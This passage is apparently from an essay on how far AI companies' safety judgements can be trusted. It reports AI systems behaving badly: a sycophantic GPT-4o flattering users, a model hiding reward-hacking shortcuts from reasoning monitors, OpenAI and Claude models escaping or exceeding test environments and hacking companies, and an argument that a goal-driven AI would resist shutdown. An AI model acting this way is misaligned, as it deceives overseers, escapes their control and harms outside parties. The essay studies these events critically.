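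Anthropic's first model is harder to assess. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed releasing it for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He believes the delay had real commercial costs. Since ChatGPT caused no catastrophe, Anthropic probably didn't prevent one by waiting. The worry about a race was better founded, because ChatGPT's success soon led other companies to rush out chatbots.

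### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and found that the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. lennxa, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's admission that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

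The company then published an unusually frank account of how it had decided to release the update. Its automated tests looked good, and in A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

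Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. The A/B tests were a particularly poor check because people tend to like being flattered, so the flattery OpenAI needed to detect would have improved the results. A company that is good at making products people like could easily mistake users' approval for evidence of safety.

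This criticism relies partly on hindsight. Testers may often feel that a model is slightly off when nothing serious is wrong, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. To know how much weight the testers' doubts deserved, OpenAI would need to count how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing the update quickly and for explaining a mistake that outsiders couldn't have reconstructed. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

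### Grok

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and it quickly caught up with its rivals. On 9 July 2025 it launched Grok 4, which did better than every other public model on several difficult tests. The day before, xAI's Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler".

This was the second serious incident in two months. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. It promised to publish those instructions, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have staff monitor Grok around the clock. It published the instructions, and on 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. But after the July incident, xAI said a faulty update had made Grok echo users' extremist posts for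 16 hours.

Around the new year, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. On 14 January 2026 Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated, "literally zero". Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children in 11 days. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the group's figure is an estimate and a sexualised image need not be a naked one. But Musk's statement was still very misleading about how serious the problem was.

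X also announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in this way. Reuters reporters tested the separate Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 about two weeks later. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X had become stricter, so the announcement may have been accurate about that account, but it would have been wrong to conclude that Grok no longer undressed people.

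xAI is the clearest case in this record of a company that was very good at building AI and bad at judging whether its safeguards would hold. It is only one company, though, and its failures were unusually visible because Grok posts its answers in public.

### Mistakes inside the companies

Outsiders wouldn't know about some errors if companies didn't report them. Google disclosed one in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. A *reasoning model* writes out its thoughts before it answers, and researchers read these thoughts to see whether it is cheating. In one training run, Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally penalised its written reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone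 who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest.

The mistake also confirmed a safety judgement. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI had reported that if a company penalises a model for *thinking* about cheating, the model may learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. They advised companies not to put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning. Google gave its accident as an example of why it follows the same policy. Builders' judgements about safety should be most reliable when, as here, they are specific, concern training methods the builders know well, and can be tested by experiment within weeks.

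Companies have done worse at judging whether they can contain models during tests. Gioino (2026) describes several incidents in *'We can't trust them completely'*. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. They had also broken into a second company. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests, which ran without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

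Companies have good reason to switch safeguards off in a test, since they can't measure how dangerous a model is if it refuses every dangerous task. But then the test environment has to contain the model, and both companies were too confident that it would. The incidents don't show that the public safeguards fail, because those weren't running. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, drew a different lesson, telling Gioino that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they have used the model. A system card can therefore be accurate about the product on sale but leave out a larger danger inside the company.

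### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far for this work over the next four years. Computing power is scarce and expensive, and a company can't use the same capacity for safety research and for training or running products. The promise was therefore a much better test of OpenAI's commitment to safety than a promise to publish a blog post would have been.

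OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The wording was open to interpretation. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which soon became a small part of the total. It also didn't say how much the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have kept the promise by providing most of the computing power towards the end. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and that it had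 said so in July 2023. But the original promise was for a specific research problem, whereas safety efforts across a whole company could include routine work that a business has to do anyway, such as filtering harmful requests.

The four years don't end until July 2027, but anyone who relied on the promise in 2023 would have expected the team to last more than ten months and to get the computing power it asked for. If OpenAI had published how much computing power the team used each year, outsiders wouldn't have needed anonymous sources to check whether it was keeping the promise.

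### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind from an AI company, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own requirements for security and safeguards. If a model's capabilities reached a level before Anthropic had met the requirements, the company would pause training or delay the release until it had. Amodei said in March 2025 that other companies followed with their own policies within a few months, and that Anthropic's commitments had so far "held up pretty well".

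Anthropic applied the policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, using the protections for the third level although it hadn't established that the model needed them. It had revised the policy several times by then, and some of the revisions weakened its requirements.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the original tests in its safety policy with broader descriptions of dangerous capabilities. It said it had learned from a year of experience and needed more flexibility. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety policies, called the new version a step backwards because vaguer thresholds make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for its third safety level so that they no longer covered sophisticated attackers among its own staff. Such attackers are very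 hard to stop, and the old requirement may have been unrealistic. But critics objected that a limit offers little protection if the company can relax it just before it applies.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic released the third version of the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training if protections fell behind. It separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving safety. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading AI development and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

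Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that the science of testing models had turned out to be too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the protections for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also argued that if it stopped while less careful competitors continued, they would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training models wouldn't have helped anyone.

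That argument might be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. Competition was an obvious reason for a company not to pause, and the promise was valuable because it seemed to bind Anthropic anyway. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Critics of a later revision in 2026 noted that Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions for a full outside review have been met, such as whether it has "significantly redacted" a report.

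### Has Anthropic kept its word?

In a narrow sense, Anthropic has mostly kept its word. Its policy always allowed for revisions, and it announced and explained the major ones publicly. If a company says "we will do this unless we change the policy" and then changes the policy, it hasn't lied. Anthropic's behaviour since then also fits the reasons it gave. A company that won't stop alone because of its competitors should be willing to stop if they do too, and in September 2026 Anthropic endorsed a possible pause in AI development.

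But many people had heard a stronger promise. In late 2025, before the largest change, Redwood Research wrote that convenient misconceptions about Anthropic were common, especially among its own employees, and that its leaders knew these beliefs were false and didn't correct them. One was that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Another was that it wouldn't impose large risks on the world because it would follow its scaling policy. Outsiders can't easily verify this accusation about what Anthropic's leaders knew. Still, a company that benefits from a misunderstanding has a responsibility to clear it up, particularly if people take jobs there because of it.

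Anthropic's scaling policy provides one of the few tests of a safety promise that became hard to keep. Anthropic carried out the parts it could manage, including costly protections for Claude Opus 4, but withdrew the most demanding part when keeping it might have meant falling behind its competitors. I don't think this proves bad faith, because an honest company could change its mind for the reasons Anthropic gave. But it suggests that outsiders should treat a company's promise to stop as a statement of its current intentions, unless someone else can enforce it.

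### Why open companies can look worse

A record of public errors is unfair to companies that admit their mistakes. Suppose one company makes 10 serious errors and discloses 8, while another makes 40 and discloses 2. Anyone who counts public errors will conclude that the first company made four times as many as the second, when it made a quarter as many. If journalists and regulators judge companies this way, the companies will learn to disclose less.

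Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Nobody outside the company would have noticed, and a rival without a schedule would have had no deadline to miss. Google also published its training error voluntarily. The Grok incidents, by contrast, happened in front of millions of people.

A fairer comparison would separate errors that a company reported first from those that users, journalists or victims discovered. The GPT-4o update belongs in the second group because users complained before OpenAI explained anything, although the company itself later revealed the testers' doubts. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI's part in it was public. This comparison would still be imperfect, because a company could report many trivial faults to seem open while hiding a serious one.

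### What nobody can score yet

Some of the most important safety judgements have no result to check. In September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. Suppose somebody else says 1 per cent, and things go well. That outcome was 75 per cent likely on Amodei's estimate and 99 per cent likely on the other person's. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now be only about 57 per cent confident in the lower estimate. A good outcome would therefore be only weak evidence of who had judged the risk better.

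Legg seems to have recognised this limit early. In 2011, when asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He had named the most likely year for human-level AI, but his range for the risk of extinction was so wide that he was close to saying he didn't know.

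## Whom should an outsider believe when AI's leading figures disagree?

Legg more or less declined to guess, but other pioneers have firm and conflicting opinions about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes where they stand now. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio took up the same cause that year. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried and has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out.

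A track record in building AI can't settle the disagreement, because the three men earned theirs through much the same work. Anyone who defers to Hinton because he helped to invent deep learning has the same reason to defer to LeCun. Their estimates are also so far apart that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is some evidence that inventing the technology doesn't make a person a reliable judge of where it leads.

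The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He thought a novice could look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records. A novice can use all of these without becoming an expert, but some are much more useful than others.

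### Following the arguments

Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they could still notice how well each expert answers the other. If LeCun had a reply to everything Hinton said and Hinton kept changing the subject, that would be some evidence for LeCun's view, though it might show only that he is the better debater.

In a public Facebook exchange in 2019, LeCun argued that people were wrong to assume an intelligent machine would want power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would stop people from switching it off if it could, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that this could happen only if people clever enough to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it such a simple goal and no safeguards.

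Russell's example shows that a machine can resist people even if nobody gave it a desire for power. LeCun's answer is about whether the builders will be careful enough. An outsider can see without technical knowledge that this shifts the disagreement to how companies behave under pressure, and LeCun's Turing Award is not evidence of expertise on that subject.

Events since then have helped Russell's side a little. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment to cheat on an evaluation, after OpenAI had switched off the safeguards. That looks a lot like a narrow goal with too little protection around it. LeCun could answer that it was an ordinary engineering failure of the kind companies learn from. He has often compared AI to jet engines, which became very safe through decades of gradual improvement. Engineers could redesign planes after crashes that killed hundreds of people,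 so much depends on whether the first really serious AI failure will also be small enough to learn from.

An outsider can clarify the question considerably this way, but not settle it. Hinton and LeCun also disagree about whether today's language models are on the path to machines that outthink us, and a novice will find it much harder to judge whose argument is stronger on that point.

### Counting the experts on each side

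AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Alexander gives results from the latest survey, which covered 1,580 researchers in 2024, mostly academics without a company affiliation. Over half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. If every researcher's opinion counts equally, Hinton's view is well within the normal range and LeCun's is further from the middle.

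A summary figure can hide a lot about the answers to the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that answers to one version of the extinction question had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 2024 result of "over half" may therefore not be a real increase.

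Wording can matter even more in questions about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for human-level machines was more than 69 years earlier than their median date for the "full automation of labor". The two milestones are not quite the same, but it is hard to see how they could be 69 years apart.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the survey's extinction question, and relays the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are.

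For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future.

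The 3 per cent and AI Impacts' "over half" can both be right. O'Donovan and colleagues' question is a good measure of what researchers think about first, but a poor measure of how likely they think a disaster is. A researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction some day and still worry most about fake videos in this year's election. The survey also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 per cent, and some of those people may have had a catastrophe in mind.

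Neither survey provides much information about people who didn't answer. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and only about 5 per cent finished it. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began, about three times the researchers' mean.

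These opinions are also more than two years old, which is a long time in AI. A survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Respondents could favour a slowdown because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, without thinking extinction is likely.

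### Why shared opinions count for less

Goldman warned novices against simply counting how many people hold each view. If a guru has a hundred followers who would believe anything the guru said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system is dangerous, and an expert is three times as likely to warn you if it is dangerous as if it is safe. A warning with that *likelihood ratio* of 3 should raise your estimate to 43 per cent. If three such experts reach the same conclusion independently, their ratios multiply to 27 and your estimate should rise to 87 per cent. But if two of them are repeating what the third told them, it should stay at 43 per cent.

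Most real experts fall between these extremes, because they learn from each other but don't believe everything they hear. Suppose each of the two colleagues always repeats a correct warning but independently catches half of the false ones. Each then multiplies the ratio by 2, which brings it to 12 (3 × 2 × 2), and your belief should be 75 per cent.

AI researchers read the same papers, train on the same benchmarks and follow the same famous people, so their mistakes are probably correlated. By a standard formula for averages, *n* correlated opinions are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, the opinions of 1,580 researchers are worth about 10 independent ones, and surveying another 10,000 people would barely change that. Nobody knows the true correlation here, but if it is positive, a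 big sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed it. The signatures show that many eminent people would publicly endorse that sentence, which was useful to know when the idea sounded eccentric. But they don't amount to hundreds of separate estimates of the risk, and someone who put it at 1 per cent could sign as honestly as someone who put it at 50.

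Someone who isn't worried about AI because LeCun isn't worried adds little evidence beyond LeCun's own opinion, and the same is true of someone who is worried because Hinton is. The most valuable opinions on either side come from people who have studied the question for themselves and could have reached a different conclusion. Bengio is a fairly good example, since he worked on AI for decades without making its dangers his main concern, then publicly changed his mind.

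### Prizes, appointments and past predictions

Goldman next suggests asking what other qualified people think of the experts. Prizes don't help an outsider choose between the three, except that Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, and favoring him for that would mostly be the halo effect.

Bengio's appointment to lead the International AI Safety Report is more relevant. Governments set up the report after a 2023 summit in Britain to review the evidence on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, and about 30 countries nominated advisers to it. But the governments may have chosen him largely because he was famous, in which case treating the appointment as separate evidence counts his fame twice.

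Goldman was more hopeful about judging experts by their past records. A novice who can't follow the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. In AI, Hinton's mistaken advice about radiologists is well known, and LeCun made a similar mistake. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no language model, even a far larger one, would learn from text alone that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

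LeCun's mistake seems more relevant than Hinton's, since his calm about AI depends partly on his low opinion of language models. But Hinton expected AI to transform a profession much faster than it did, and a person with that habit might also expect disaster too soon. Neither man has made enough safety judgements to score. Even a good record of short-run predictions might not help us choose between them, because the most accurate forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were no more or less worried than the others.

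### What interests do to a statement

The remaining source of evidence is the experts' interests. Ignoring everyone who has money at stake throws away a lot of information. The psychologists Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues proposed a better approach in 2016. In their model, what an expert says depends on what is true, how much the expert knows, and how trustworthy the expert is. The listener uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards from the statement to the truth.

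Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that a new model is safe. A disinterested expert who examines it will reassure you in 95 per cent of cases where it is safe and in 10 per cent of cases where it isn't. That expert's reassurance should raise your confidence to 97 per cent (0.76 ÷ 0.78). Now suppose an equally qualified expert owns shares in the company and would reassure you in 95 per cent of safe cases and 70 per cent of unsafe ones. This expert's reassurance should raise your confidence only to 84 per cent.

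Shareholders, however, don't like to give warnings, so when one does, they probably have a good reason.

| Statement | How often, if the model is safe | How often, if it is unsafe | Your belief that it is safe, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert reassures | 95% | 10% | 97% |
| Interested expert reassures | 95% | 70% | 84% |
| Disinterested expert warns | 5% | 90% | 18% |
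| Interested expert warns, at a cost | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Interested expert warns, and warnings pay | 30% | 30% | 80% |

The shareholder's warning raises your belief in danger from 20 to 60 per cent. Lawyers call this a *statement against interest*, and courts have long given such statements extra weight. But in the table the disinterested expert's warning is still stronger, because that expert reports most of the dangers and the shareholder hides most of them. The shareholder's warning would be stronger only if the prospect of losing money also prevented nearly all false alarms. If the shareholder warned in just 1 per cent of safe cases, your belief in danger should rise to 88 per cent, compared with 82 for the disinterested expert.

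The last row describes a shareholder who can profit from warnings, perhaps because they attract attention or bring in rules that hurt competitors. If such a person warns as often when the model is safe as when it isn't, the warning isn't evidence either way, and your belief that the model is safe should stay at 80 per cent. In an intermediate case, where the shareholder warns in 15 per cent of safe cases and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, a warning should raise your belief in danger from 20 to 33 per cent.

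Often you don't know which kind of expert you are listening to. If you think the speaker is equally likely to be the disinterested expert or the shareholder who finds warnings costly, a reassurance should make you about 90 per cent confident of safety, and a warning should make you 75 per cent confident of danger. A warning should also make you trust the speaker more, because the disinterested expert gives warnings more often. The chance that you are listening to the shareholder falls from 50 to 31 per cent.

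Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low rather than very low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1. This was a specific admission about a product it was about to sell, with no obvious benefit to the company except a reputation for honesty. A chief executive who says that AI in general might destroy the world admits much less, because the remark also applies to competitors and implies that the company's product is very powerful.

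### The 2026 dispute over motives

In the autumn of 2026 people argued about which row of the table AI leaders belong in. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. A leading researcher who had stayed at the company then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing of their companies' most powerful models before release.

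Other powerful people dismissed these worries. Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called them "made up". President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

Associated Press reporters asked what Anthropic and OpenAI had to gain from their warnings about AI safety. In the version ABC News carried, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, hacking incidents or AI's use in war. A shorter version in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook. Rolfes thought the biggest companies were presenting themselves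 as the safest investment just before selling shares to the public, and were building a "moat" that smaller competitors couldn't cross. Anthropic told the reporters that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

Alexander thinks the accusations are clearly false. He argues that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. Amodei, for example, took part in a long discussion of superintelligence and its risks in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried that competing companies would neglect safety in a race to be first. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI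 existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

This is strong evidence that Amodei, at least, means what he says, since nobody in 2013 could have been trying to raise the share price of a company founded in 2021. It is harder to tell whether Altman does, because his public statements have changed more. He said in 2023 that he didn't expect us all to go extinct, and by 2026 he was giving warnings again. He may have changed his mind twice for good reasons, but his public worry has also tended to suit OpenAI's needs.

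The long-held worry that Alexander points to is good evidence of sincerity but rather weak evidence of danger. Someone who was already worried in 2013, before any of today's models existed, might have been just as worried in 2026 whatever the models had turned out to be like. In the terms of the table, that person would warn about as often in a safe world as in an unsafe one, for reasons unrelated to money. The same applies to LeCun, who has been unworried for many years. It would be more informative to hear what has recently surprised either of them.

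People who gave up money are persuasive in a similar way. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Such sacrifices suggest that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Stockton Rush trusted his submersible enough to travel in it, and he died when it imploded.

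Alexander's point about unaffiliated experts matters more for judging whether AI is dangerous, since their opinions would be evidence even if every chief executive were lying. He slightly overstates it when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned. People without company shares can also have other things at stake.

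| Speaker | Position | What it could gain them | What it could cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Altman | AI may endanger everyone; regulate it | Influence over the rules; a barrier to small competitors | Strict rules; nervous investors |
| Huang | The fears are made up | Continued demand for chips | Little, unless a disaster happens |
| LeCun | Extinction is very unlikely | Freedom and funding for his company | Little, unless a disaster happens |
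| Bengio | Catastrophe is a real possibility | Support for the safety non-profit he founded | The respect of some colleagues |
| Coxon | The companies are acting irresponsibly | Attention and influence | His job and probably millions of dollars |

Huang's reassurance is the easiest to assess. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI company and would lose from a slowdown, so he is close to being an expert with a financial interest in reassuring people, and should change their minds very little. His example doesn't quite disprove the theory that warnings are profitable, though some people argue that he would give them too if they were. Warnings that led to barriers against new competitors would help the leading AI companies, but Nvidia sells to everyone and does better when there are more customers.

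In *Sam Altman says trust me*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that people shouldn't take Altman, Huang or Senator Bernie Sanders at their word. Sanders had said that AI is probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marcus replies that we have solid grounds for estimating that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, while comparable claims about AI are speculation. He is equally critical of the companies. He says that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and he compares letting AI companies decide what is safe to letting cigarette companies do so.

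The cigarette comparison is a good argument against Huang's faith that companies will hold back unsafe products, and against Altman's request for trust. But it is a poor argument against the warnings, since tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was deadly. Whether these leaders are honest is a separate question from whether AI is very dangerous. Marcus, for example, rejects both the companies' promises and their predictions of doom.

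Much of the argument about motives also confuses what a person gains from a statement with why they made it. Shoker and Rolfes could be right about who benefits even if every executive is sincerely afraid, because people can believe their own warnings and still propose remedies that serve their interests. So an outsider could reasonably believe Amodei and Altman when they say they are afraid, treat their fear as modest evidence of danger, and give no special weight to the rules their companies favor.

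### The unilateralist's curse

Even completely honest founders may be an unrepresentative group. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people can each take an action alone that would affect everybody, and each must judge whether it would do more good than harm. The action will happen if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so in practice the most optimistic person decides, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

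Suppose that starting a certain kind of AI company would be bad for the world, by one unit on some scale. Each person who considers it makes an honest estimate, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single person would wrongly conclude that the company is a good idea about 16 per cent of the time. If 5 people decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. The chance rises to 82 per cent with 10 people and 97 per cent with 20.

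Outsiders deciding whom to defer to mostly hear from people who chose to build AI. If 100 equally able people consider founding an AI company and only the five most optimistic do it, those five will on average be about two standard deviations more optimistic than the whole group. Even if they are all honest and well informed, their agreement with each other is poor evidence that they are right, because the people who were less optimistic didn't found companies.

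A person who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may still found an AI company, believing that a careful company will make things safer. The curse selects for optimism about this plan rather than about AI's dangers, which Amodei evidently takes seriously. It therefore gives outsiders little reason to discount his forecasts of danger, but good reason to discount his belief that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race. The same discount applies to the founders of other companies with the same plan.

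The exact percentages above are unrealistic, because people found companies for many reasons besides a careful estimate of the public good, and their errors aren't independent. Founders can also reply that once one company is building powerful AI, a second is deciding only whether to take part, not whether the technology should exist. Taking part could then be sensible even if the first company should never have started. But this reply depends on how much good a careful latecomer can do, and the people who act on it will tend to be those with the highest estimates.

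Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should act more as the group would, for example by going ahead only if a typical member would agree. Outsiders can similarly seek out equally capable people who considered founding or joining an AI company and decided against it. These people rarely give interviews, since a decision not to start a company is seldom news.

Public warnings are subject to the same selection in reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI employ thousands of people, any of whom could resign and post about it, and the ones who do will usually be among the most frightened. Coxon's fears may be entirely justified, but neither he nor Amodei is a randomly chosen AI researcher. His report that colleagues say alarming things in private is more useful than how afraid he is, because an anonymous survey of the staff could check it.

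### Living with the disagreement

None of this shows conclusively whether Hinton or LeCun is right, and an outsider doesn't have to pick one. If you give them equal weight, using 30 per cent for Hinton, the middle of his range, and zero for LeCun, your own estimate should be about 15 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, you would have to be about 97 per cent sure that LeCun is the one to believe, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that much confidence in a novice.

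A weakness of averaging is that anyone can raise the result by naming a huge number. If a stranger claims that a new kitchen appliance has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world, you shouldn't give the claim a tenth of the weight and add nine points to your estimate. People have to earn weight first, and Hinton has earned some through his knowledge of the technology and arguments that other specialists take seriously. Researchers who don't depend on him also often give estimates in the same range. LeCun's case for being given weight is nearly as strong, and if his arguments about language models turn out to be right, he should get more weight and the average should fall.

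The average also changes less than you might expect if you trust one man more than the other. Trusting LeCun twice as much as Hinton gives 10 per cent, and trusting Hinton twice as much as LeCun gives 20 per cent, both higher risks than engineers would accept for a bridge.

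## How should employees weigh their leaders' safety judgements?

Employees of an AI company have to decide whether to help build the next model, whereas outsiders who can't choose between Hinton and LeCun can average their estimates and do nothing more. Employees can follow an instruction while doubting the judgement behind it, but this becomes harder to justify as the possible harm grows.

### What employees know, and what might bias them

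Employees see evidence that their company never publishes, and they can watch their leaders make decisions. They may know whether the chief executive asks for bad news, and what happened the last time a test result threatened a launch date. OpenAI's Superalignment team knew firsthand that the company was turning down its requests for computing power. An employee who wrote down what leaders predicted in meetings could, after a few years, have a better record of their calibration than any outsider could assemble from interviews.

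But how much employees see depends on their jobs. Someone who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, may know little more about the company's biology safeguards than a careful reader of its system card.

Most employees also own shares in the company, or expect to. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) that owning shares can bias what a person believes about safety, and can also give someone who sees a danger clearly a reason to put up with it. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep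 thinking about it.

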